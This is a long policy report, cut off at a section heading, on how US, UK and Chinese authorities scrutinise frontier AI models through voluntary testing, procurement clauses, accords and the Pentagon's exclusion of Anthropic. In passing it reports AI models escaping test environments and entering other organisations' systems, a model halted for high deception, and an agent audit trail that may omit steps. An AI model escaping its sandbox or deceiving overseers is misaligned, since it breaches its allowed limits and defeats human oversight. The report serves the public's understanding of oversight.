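# How governments scrutinise AI models beyond voluntary pre-release review: procurement, cyber benchmarks, export controls and enforcement after release

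## What voluntary review before release covers and what it leaves out

Several governments test advanced AI models before public release. They focus on frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time, and mostly test whether a model could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological or chemical weapon. In the United States and Britain, this testing takes the form of voluntary review, which a developer may decline.

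Governments also have powers that don't require a developer's consent. They buy software, license exports, and enforce privacy and consumer law, and some have passed laws specifically for AI. This report calls any such legal or commercial power a lever if a government can use it to learn about a model or to change how a company builds, sells or uses it. How much these levers add depends on what voluntary review already does.

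### What a government test consists of

Commercial models have safeguards, which are training and filters that make them refuse dangerous requests. A tester who gets only refusals learns how good the safeguards are but very little about what the model could do without them, which matters because attackers sometimes get round safeguards. Developers therefore often give the US government versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the AI testing body of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is part of the Commerce Department.

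Outside testers don't need a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. They can send questions to a copy running on the developer's machines. Most leading American developers keep the weights secret because anyone who has them can run and alter the model.

Staff from other agencies may join CAISI's tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Findings therefore go to CAISI, other security officials and, if they choose to share them, the developer. The public sees only what CAISI or the company decides to publish, and CAISI has published nothing lately. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that Congress began asking in August 2026 why the reports had stopped.

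Testing methods are also unsettled, especially for AI agents, models that carry out many steps on their own. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, told the Associated Press that older tests looked only at the end result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. An agent can do that and still make a serious mistake along the way, which a tester will notice only by reading every step, and there is no standard process for doing this yet.

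### The American agreements

In July 2023 President Joe Biden announced voluntary safety pledges by leading AI companies. His later executive order created the AI Safety Institute, a small Commerce Department unit that would set standards and test models before release. Ben Buchanan, who helped draft the pledges, told David E. Sanger (2026) that the administration had recognised at the time that pledges alone would not be enough. For a while, developers also had to share safety test results with the government. *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that President Donald Trump repealed Biden's order on the first day of his second term and that his administration cancelled this requirement.

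The testing continued under the Trump administration. The institute had announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025, and CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to fit the new administration's priorities. On May 5, 2026, CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It then had agreements with all five companies that Tom's Hardware, in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, counted as the major American labs, a list that did not include Meta.

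NIST said CAISI had carried out more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. The agreements are therefore in regular use, but the total shows little else. The agreements cover assessments both before and after release, and NIST did not say how many were of each kind or what any developer had changed as a result.

CAISI, the body that does this work, is small, with a budget of $10 million a year. It has no permanent legal standing, and bills to give it some have not passed. One director, Collin Burns, lasted four days; Tom's Hardware cites reports that White House officials disliked Burns's past employment at Anthropic. The next, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. In the autumn CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after Trump told agencies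 to stop using the term "artificial intelligence". Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this will soften the centre's findings, while others think closeness to the president might bring it money and standing.

### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

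In April 2026 Anthropic announced its Mythos model and gave it only to selected partners, to let them strengthen their defences before a wider release. The model's ability to find software flaws alarmed officials, and a White House team drafted an order that would have put new models through an extended government review. Trump scrapped the order in May after a last-minute call from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, according to the Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*. The Treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff then pressed for a slimmer version, which Trump signed on June 2.

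Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), created the label "covered frontier model" for a model whose cyber abilities pass a classified threshold. It also directed officials to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under that framework, a developer can ask whether a model still in development qualifies. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The developer can also help officials choose those partners, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure. The release to partners may come well before the public release.

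Trump also barred officials from using the section on frontier models as authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The bar applies only to that section, and a later clause preserves agencies' existing legal authority. In the same month, the administration used export law against two of Anthropic's Claude models.

The order shifted responsibility from CAISI towards the security agencies. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, helps to set the threshold and decides which models pass it. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objected that this leaves no outsider able to catch an error, and that there are no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner. It proposed that federally funded research centres act as independent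 assessors, which would cause some delay, and that NIST publish the criteria.

Officials finished the framework by the August 1 deadline. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* cited people familiar with the plans, who said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had still not seen the details when the White House held its briefing on August 4, although the order had told officials to design the framework with developers. The same people expected it to resemble the evaluations already under way. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported after the briefing that the plan would exempt open models. Later in August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official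 says*).

The framework's text stayed secret, and objections came quickly. By September 3 federal agencies were facing a lawsuit (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). Days later more than two dozen groups from left and right asked Trump to publish the document. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes their commercial worry: the White House had previewed the rules to a selected group that largely left out smaller and open-source developers, who must now decide whether to opt in to terms they have not read. CBS News (2026) reported on September 10 that nothing obliges the government to release results or name the participants. The framework was still secret on October 6, when Democrats in Congress were pressing for it (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). There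 has been no sign of its release since.

### The September accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now owned by SpaceX) signed the 308-word White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and use for dangerous abilities and unintended access to other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor assesses it again, and an independent board committee receives the reports.

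None of the four commitments involves a government tester, so the accord is separate from the June framework and does not extend it. The accord also creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding", as quoted by WBOI in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), and the signatories accepted only that writing the steps into law might make sense "over time". Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill with many of the same elements, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Sanger reported that the companies also promised to embed outside experts with the power to blow the whistle, but neither Mascellino nor Crowell & Moring lists this among the commitments.

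Dates followed on December 3, after the companies met with the administration's AI task force, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). By December 31, 2026, the companies are to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for implementing the controls. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards, and they "will aim" to have held a board committee meeting on compliance. None of these dates has arrived yet. As of November, the administration had not said how it would check compliance. A company that hires an outside evaluator can also restrict what the evaluator sees or end the arrangement.

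### Britain and China

Britain's counterpart to CAISI is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in 2025. It too tests unreleased models by agreement with their developers, and it publishes much of what it finds. Sanger calls it far larger and more powerful than the American body, and its budget is about eight times CAISI's. Its power comes from staff, money and reputation. It is a research organisation inside a government department and has no authority to demand a model or delay a release.

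China makes some review before release compulsory. Since August 2023, its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, before they offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion. By the end of 2024, the regulator had registered 302 such services. Much of the assessment concerns what a chatbot will say, beginning with political content. The requirement applies to services for the public in mainland China, so it largely leaves out companies that only do research or that publish model weights for users abroad. Foreign governments can learn little from this review about whether a Chinese model can break into a network.

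### What falls outside

Developers can decline to take part in the American and British arrangements, and those that do take part can release their models whatever the testers find. In the best-known recent case of a developer holding a model back for safety reasons, OpenAI itself chose to end work on GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after the model showed high levels of deception. Sanger, who reported the decision, does not connect it with any government test. A company under more commercial pressure could have decided otherwise.

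Timing is another weakness. A test before release examines one version of a model, but developers keep updating models and connecting them to new tools. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, told the Los Angeles Times that the time between model generations "is measured in weeks", so a 30-day window is a long time for the company but gives the tester little time to work. CAISI's agreements do allow assessments after release, so this gap is partly due to limited staff and money. Some harm also occurs before any pre-release review can prevent it. Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models got out of test environments onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta have reported testing incidents of their own. In October, CAISI, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA responded with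 ten practices for such incidents, including notifying the government. The practices are voluntary, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* makes clear.

Open-weight models are the largest gap in voluntary review. Anyone can download the weights once they are published, and nobody can recall them, so a check before release is more valuable for these models than for any others. Yet the American framework reportedly exempts them. Many of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies, which have little reason to show an unreleased model to the NSA. Governments can download and test these models, but only after release.

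### The case for keeping it voluntary

Defenders of voluntary review point first to the access it provides. No federal statute now obliges a developer to show the government an unreleased model, let alone one without its safeguards, yet CAISI has seen such models many times. Companies share them because they trust the testers to protect trade secrets and because they get useful findings back. If the same officials could use a finding to stop a release, a company's lawyers might advise it to show as little as the law allowed. This seems to me a real risk, and it is the strongest argument for keeping review voluntary, though nobody has tested it on frontier models in the United States.

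The other argument for voluntary agreements is speed. CAISI wrote its agreements to be flexible and could renegotiate them within months, while Congress has yet to pass even a bill to make the centre permanent. Sacks defended the September accord as "far better than waiting years for some international agreement". Axios reported in *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026) that the prevailing view in the White House in May was that light regulation would win the AI race. But the dispute does not follow party lines, as more than 60 Trump supporters, including Steve Bannon, called in a letter for the government to test and approve the most powerful models before release.

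The argument from access has merit, but it supports a well-staffed testing body that developers have reason to trust. A centre with $10 million, no permanent head and no published reports is weaker than the body defenders describe. The argument also doesn't apply to companies that don't take part.

### Five levers and four questions

The other powers fall into five kinds:

- Purchasing rules rely on the government's weight as a customer. An agency can write conditions into its contracts, or it can shut a company out with a supply chain risk designation, a US finding that a supplier endangers government systems.
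- Cybersecurity benchmarks measure how well a model attacks computers, often in a cyber range, which is a simulated network built for the purpose. A score compels nothing by itself, but officials can attach consequences to it.
- Export controls require a licence before a technology goes abroad. The US Commerce Department can impose the requirement on a single company through what it calls an "is informed" letter.
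- Regional laws include state statutes in California, New York and Illinois and the European Union's AI Act. The Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and go into many products, and its first investigative step is a request for information, a formal demand for documents or answers.
- Enforcement after release applies privacy, consumer and online-safety law to models already in public use.

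A government may hold a formal power that has never influenced a developer, so a power should be judged by how it has worked in practice. Four questions are enough to do this. Has a government used the power on a named model or developer? Did officials learn anything from using it? Did the developer change its conduct? Did the action survive legal challenge, and could the government, the company and its users tolerate the burden it imposed?

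Voluntary review has covered five named developers and let officials examine models that nobody else outside the companies had seen, for very little public money. There is little public evidence that it has changed what developers do. NIST credits the agreements with "driving voluntary product improvements" but names none. Legal disputes are unlikely because a developer that objects to a test can leave.

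## The US government's contract clause for language models

A government that buys software can set conditions without passing a new law, by writing them into its contract with the seller (the prime contractor). Many sellers build their products on another company's model, so they have to put the same conditions into their contracts with that company, a step lawyers call flowdown. A seller that breaks the conditions can lose the contract, and the model's developer then loses the income from that sale.

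The General Services Administration (GSA) handles purchasing for much of the federal government. Agencies can order from its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of contracts whose terms GSA has already agreed with the sellers. In 2026 GSA wrote a clause, numbered GSAR 552.239-7001, for contracts that involve large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI model behind chatbots. It published drafts in March and June and the final text on September 28, and the clause took effect on October 19. Most of the changes made during drafting were concessions to suppliers.

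### The policy on ideological bias

Part of the clause comes from Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed on July 23, 2025. The order allows agencies to buy only LLMs that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". According to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), a model must be "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". The order told agencies to write the principles into new contracts and, where practicable, existing ones. If an agency ended a contract because the vendor broke it and failed to fix the problem in reasonable time, the vendor would pay the cost of removing the model.

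*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a December 11 memo from White House budget director Russell Vought, instructed agencies on how to carry out the order. Hickok (2026) objected in Lawfare that the memo lets vendors evaluate themselves and does little about contracts already in place. The order gave agencies until March 11, 2026, 90 days after the memo, to adopt procedures. GSA's first draft, released on March 6, went further than self-evaluation by giving the government a right to run its own tests.

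### How the text changed between March and September

The most contentious part of the March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), gave the government a licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing a request because of the company's own policies. A developer whose usage policy ruled out surveillance, for example, could not have let its model refuse a lawful surveillance task. GSA added that nobody would have to retrain a model or alter its weights, so the clause targeted usage policies and filters. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* noted at the time that the wording echoed the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

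GSA dropped the phrase in June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The Professional Services Council, a trade group for contractors, welcomed the narrower licence in its August comments but also had many complaints (PSC, 2026). A law-firm analysis published by Mondaq (2026) compares the June and September texts point by point and does not list the phrase among the changes, so the September text seems to leave it out too.

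The March draft also banned foreign AI, including any component that a non-US entity had made or controlled. Modern software mixes components from many countries, and the industry criticised the ban as far too broad. By June GSA had softened it to a requirement to "maximize the use of" American systems, as Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) describe in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. The final clause keeps this requirement.

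GSA then made an exception for "fully open" models, whose developers have published the architecture, weights, code and training data. Sellers need not pass down the rules on foreign control for these models. Open-weight models don't qualify if their developers keep the data and code private. The exception therefore excludes most of the leading Chinese open models, which separate purchase bans also target.

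The March draft's bias provision required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to follow the two principles, and it named "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an example of an ideological dogma. In June GSA made the duty more specific, forbidding contractors to introduce partisan bias through training data, fine-tuning or system prompts (a company's standing instructions to its model). Contractors and civil-liberties groups both objected. In September GSA replaced nearly all of this with a duty to use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity when someone asks for facts. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, welcomed the change and said it reflected "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually", as Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’*. However, the executive order remains in force, and contractors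 must still hand over documents about the principles on request.

GSA had the most trouble deciding who should be responsible for the duties. In March it made the seller responsible for every company behind its product. The June draft defined four roles (developer, operator, integrator and service provider) and added a companion clause for each. The duties would have applied to the whole supply chain, including companies with no federal contract, as Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) explain in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*.

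GSA received more than 75 comments by the August deadline. Nvidia argued that the rule would shut open models out of federal work, because their publishers may never receive government data and could not meet duties to protect it. Palantir, which sells a platform that runs other companies' models, called it "fundamentally flawed and irrational" to hold a platform to standards for models outside its control, and asked GSA to withdraw the rule (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

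GSA largely adopted Nvidia's position. Among subcontractors, the final clause covers only those that handle government data, which is close to Nvidia's proposal that duties "should follow the data, not the model's authorship". Palantir got much less of what it wanted, because the seller remains responsible for the whole product.

### What the final clause lets the government see and do

The clause applies when the government buys a product in which an LLM is a "material feature" and when government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* lists chatbots, agents and AI-based document tools among the products the clause covers. The clause does not cover a contractor's own back-office use of AI or products in which the LLM is incidental.

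According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), officials may run automated assessments of a covered model for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and anything else they choose. Under the March draft, the agency would use its own benchmarks to test the version of the system that government users have, and the contractor would supply the interfaces needed to run them. The government could keep its methods secret, which would make it harder for a company to train a model to pass the tests.

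This kind of test examines the product with its safeguards on and starts only once the product is for sale, unlike many of CAISI's voluntary tests. However, an agency can repeat it throughout the contract as the developer updates the model.

The government may also suspend use of a model "at any time". GSA's June draft would have allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed a performance problem, so the final text is harsher on suppliers on this point.

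Other duties give officials information without requiring a test. The deadlines below come from Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), except the seven-day one, which Will reported.

| Event | When the seller must tell the government |
|---|---|
| The seller plans to add or replace a model | 30 calendar days beforehand, in writing |
| The developer announces that it will retire a model | 5 business days after the developer's notice |
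| A change materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes answers worse | Within 7 calendar days |
| The seller learns that it has materially broken the clause | Within 72 hours |
| A security incident may affect government data in the model | Within 72 hours of discovery, then daily until resolved |

The June draft would have required a report of any incident at any company in the chain that handled government data, even if the data was never at risk. GSA narrowed this requirement and now accepts reports that a company has already filed under other federal cybersecurity rules, if they contain the same information and the contracting officer gets them at the same time.

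For agents, the system must give officials a summary of the steps it records, both on screen and in an audit trail. MeriTalk notes that the summary covers only these recorded steps, not the model's internal reasoning. It could help officials spot the mid-task mistakes that Kapoor described, but it could also omit a dangerous step.

Sellers must also disclose, after due diligence, whether anyone has modified the model at a foreign government's request or to comply with foreign requirements. China's content rules are an obvious target, but read literally, the duty would also cover changes an American developer made to comply with the EU's AI Act. Few other rules would routinely inform the US government of the changes foreign regulators have got developers to make.

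If an agency ends an order because the contractor broke the terms, the contractor pays at most 25% of the order's value towards decommissioning (removing the system), or $500,000 on a $2 million order. This penalty is modest, and losing future federal business would matter far more to a large company.

### A model update in the middle of a contract

Suppose an agency orders a tool from a small software company to summarise case files, and the tool sends each file to an LLM on a developer's servers. The clause applies because the LLM is central to the product and the files are government data. Since the developer handles the files, the seller must pass the relevant duties on to it and use its best efforts to check beforehand that the developer can protect the files.

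Six months later, the developer announces that a new version will replace the current one in 60 days. The seller has five business days to tell the agency's contracting officer. It must also give written notice at least 30 days before it switches the tool to the new version, and use its best efforts to give the agency access to that version. The agency can then run its benchmarks on the new model and suspend the tool if it is not satisfied with the results.

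The seller must report within seven days if the new version is easier to prompt into giving unsafe answers. If the update exposes some of the files, the seller must report that within 72 hours of discovering it, then send daily status reports until it has resolved the incident. It must also keep the evidence for 90 days.

The seller can do all this only if the developer tells it what has changed. Developers often update models with little explanation, and a small customer may learn of a change only after it has been made. Legal 500 therefore advises sellers to secure rights to this information in their supplier agreements before bidding.

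If a developer refuses to sign such an agreement, the seller has to find another model or give up the order, because it stays responsible for complying with the clause whether or not it controls the model. If the developer signs and then replaces the model without warning, the seller can pursue it for breach of their contract. The seller must still report any material violation to the agency within 72 hours of learning of it, and the agency can suspend the tool. The agency cannot order the developer to restore the old version or explain the new one, because it has no contract with the developer.

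The pressure on a developer therefore depends on how much it wants federal sales. A developer that sells directly to agencies is the prime contractor and must meet every duty in the clause. One that sells to them through a few small resellers might reasonably decide the paperwork isn't worth it.

The situation is simpler if the seller downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own approved servers. The publisher never sees the files and has no obligations to the government. It also can't change the seller's copy, so the model changes only when the seller changes it.

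### How strong the remaining objections are

The most serious complaint concerns companies that sell agencies a model built by another developer. In its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of federal suppliers, argued that companies can answer only for what they control. A company that integrates someone else's model cannot guarantee the model's neutrality, stop the developer's staff from reviewing content or force the developer to disclose intermediate steps. GSA met part of this complaint by weakening the neutrality duty and requiring disclosure only of intermediate steps that the system records.

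The government still has a good reason to keep the seller responsible. An agency can enforce a contract only against the company that signed it, and the seller chose the model. If sellers could blame their suppliers whenever something went wrong, the agency could hold nobody responsible for the product. However, the rule favours companies big enough to bargain with a frontier developer.

GSA also kept a provision that contractors dislike, which gives the clause priority over their standard commercial terms. Agencies have reason to want this priority, because a developer's standard terms could otherwise undo the clause's ban on using government data to train models for other customers without permission. BSA, a software trade group, warned in its comments on the June draft that the rule would limit federal access to leading AI products. Other companies told GSA that they might sell to agencies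 through other channels. It is too early to tell whether they will, and the final text is milder than the version they objected to.

Civil-liberties groups worry more about the government's discretion. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told Will that she did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant and feared that officials could use the phrase to reject companies whose output they disliked. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the shorter text left less room for political misuse, but still some. Their concern looks justified, because the clause leaves its test undefined and lets the government suspend a model at any time.

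Palantir also argued that GSA has no independent legal authority to make a rule for the whole government. GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", a departure from its own regulations that takes effect before formal rulemaking, and has promised another round of public comment. Palantir's argument does not appear to have reached a court.

### Testing by GSA and CAISI

GSA needs expertise to use its right to test. On March 18, 2026, less than two weeks after the first draft, it signed an agreement with CAISI to improve the evaluation of models on USAi, a platform where agencies can try models before buying them. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) promised methods for assessing models before deployment and tools for measuring their performance afterwards. GSA added that CAISI would help with hands-on testing in real federal work and the two would write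 guidelines and checklists for other agencies.

Neither agency appears to have published any results from the partnership. When FedScoop asked GSA in March what its tests looked like and whether it would make them public, a spokesman did not reply.

By May, agencies could rerun evaluations on a USAi dashboard to see whether a model had got worse or become more likely to disclose information it shouldn't, according to FedScoop's *GSA touts federal AI adoption despite unanswered ROI questions*. GSA had not yet told them how often to check. FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026) reported in October that GSA had since begun charging agencies for USAi, and that an official presented GSA's handling of acquisition and testing as part of what they pay for.

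GSA's dealings with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, predate the clause but are the best evidence of what happens when GSA's testers find a problem. In September 2025, GSA made a deal with xAI to offer Grok to agencies after GSA's AI safety team found that Grok 4 met its guidelines, according to FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*.

By February 2026 a GSA team was circulating a report that Grok too readily did what users asked when it ran without extra filters. The report described "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026) revealed the report and said that Grok had stayed off USAi largely because of safety concerns. Officials had nonetheless been told to put xAI's logo on the site. GSA also kept Grok on its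 purchasing schedule, so agencies could still buy it. Josh Gruenbaum, who runs federal purchasing at GSA, said the agency had followed its established procedures.

The same newspaper reported that a classified NSA review in November 2024 had found security concerns with Grok that other models did not share, and that this had discouraged some parts of the Pentagon from using it. Government buyers can therefore learn a good deal about a model without a special contract clause, and the findings sometimes affect what they buy. Nothing in these accounts suggests that xAI changed Grok because of either review.

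No agency has publicly reported using the clause's assessment or suspension rights. The clause has been in force for less than seven weeks, and GSA planned to begin adding it to its schedule contracts only in November. An agency could also run an assessment without telling the public. The only visible effect so far is that law firms are telling sellers to renegotiate their contracts with model suppliers.

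## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

In March 2026 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. Such a designation goes further than buying from another supplier, because it also stops other contractors from using the company's products in specified government work. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its Claude models for every lawful purpose. The department's demand was close to the "any lawful" wording in GSA's first draft clause. One court has since struck down one designation, and another has upheld the other.

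### The contract and the two disputed uses

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in March 2025 it started using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into the Pentagon's work.

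Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than the one for commercial customers. For example, it permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon can kill without a human making the decision.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform, and the Pentagon demanded a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to give up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

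On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree, or the department would designate it a supply chain risk. Hegseth also raised the possibility of instead declaring Anthropic essential under the Defense Production Act and compelling it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

### The directives and the designations

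In a social media post on the afternoon of February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth posted an order to designate the company. His post also forbade any business that works with the military from conducting "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even on unrelated work.

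Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, afterwards wrote a four-page risk memo dated March 2. Hegseth signed the designations on March 3, and the company received notice on March 4. That morning, Michael was still emailing Amodei about a new contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close here". The department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Claude within 180 days and barred contractors from using it in Pentagon work.

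Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because challenges under one of the statutes have to go to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the directives and one designation on March 26. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation on April 8, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court weighed the financial risk to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war. That designation has stayed in force.

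### What each statute requires

Congress enacted the older statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252, because it feared attacks on military systems through a globalised technology industry. The newer statute is 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA).

| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct feared | Sabotage, malicious insertion of unwanted functions, or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious insertion of unwanted functions, extraction of data, or other manipulation |
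| Required findings | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same, plus an urgent national security interest if the agency acts before hearing the supplier |
| Work affected here | The Pentagon's national security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons | Pentagon systems generally, and contractors' performance of Pentagon contracts |
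| Outcome in court | Struck down on August 27, 2026 | Upheld on September 25, 2026, by 2 votes to 1 |

Section 3252 also requires the secretary to tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures the department considered and why they would not work. Pentagon regulations add a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. The statute gives the secretary no power over other agencies or over a contractor's unrelated business. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers accepted even narrower limits in court, saying that a contractor holding a general licence could still use Claude to write software for a national security system.

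A standard contract clause applies a FASCSA exclusion to contractors by forbidding them to use the product "as part of the performance of the contract". The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* points out that this leaves it unclear whether ordinary business software is covered. For example, a contractor might do its accounts with a tool that contains Claude, and those accounts indirectly support its Pentagon work.

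### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin held on August 27 that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. She relied mainly on the officials' own words. Hegseth had condemned the company's "arrogance" and ideology, and Michael had written in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The two usage limits, by contrast, had been in place for years without anyone at the Pentagon calling them a security risk.

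The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the contract term in silence. Lin objected that the government had also argued Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said, so agreeing to the term would not have removed the supposed danger. She also thought that nobody who truly feared sabotage would have threatened to compel the company to supply Claude, or kept negotiating a contract after the designation.

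The designation also failed under Section 3252. Lin read the statute as covering covert acts, but Anthropic had stated its limits openly. The department had not discussed less intrusive measures with Congress, and its risk assessment came from Michael, the negotiator, instead of the under secretary for intelligence. It also gave Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand, which violated due process. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with the company.

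Lin did not order anyone to buy Claude, and the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier and to end its contracts lawfully. She also rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his powers.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling and the dissent

The case in Washington depended mainly on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that it must mean something hostile, because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" in the same list. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, took it to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On that reading, a company that trains a model to refuse certain tasks is manipulating it. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain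 Risk* (2026) reported, but considered them irrelevant.

The majority also accepted that no less intrusive measure would work, because reviewing each system for its use of Claude would have caused delay and uncertainty. In its view, Hegseth could reasonably prefer a complete break. On free speech, the judges found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. The department had tolerated the company's advocacy on AI safety for years and had kept trying to do business with it. On due process, they thought a chance to respond after the decision was enough, given the urgency. The department considered Anthropic's objections and reaffirmed the designation on June 3, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*.

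Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts, like the others in the law's list. Otherwise, she warned, a contractor whose lawful restrictions the secretary dislikes must drop them or "risk being designated a national security threat", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. In her view, Congress passed the law to guard against threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to deal with an American company that openly builds safety limits into its products.

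Contract lawyers say the majority's reading might cover other companies. For example, a cloud provider that can cut off a customer for not paying could count as a risk because it can deny the government access. The department would still have to find that exclusion was necessary and that no milder measure would work. But the majority accepted those findings in Anthropic's case with little scrutiny, so the requirement may not protect suppliers much.

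### How both rulings can stand

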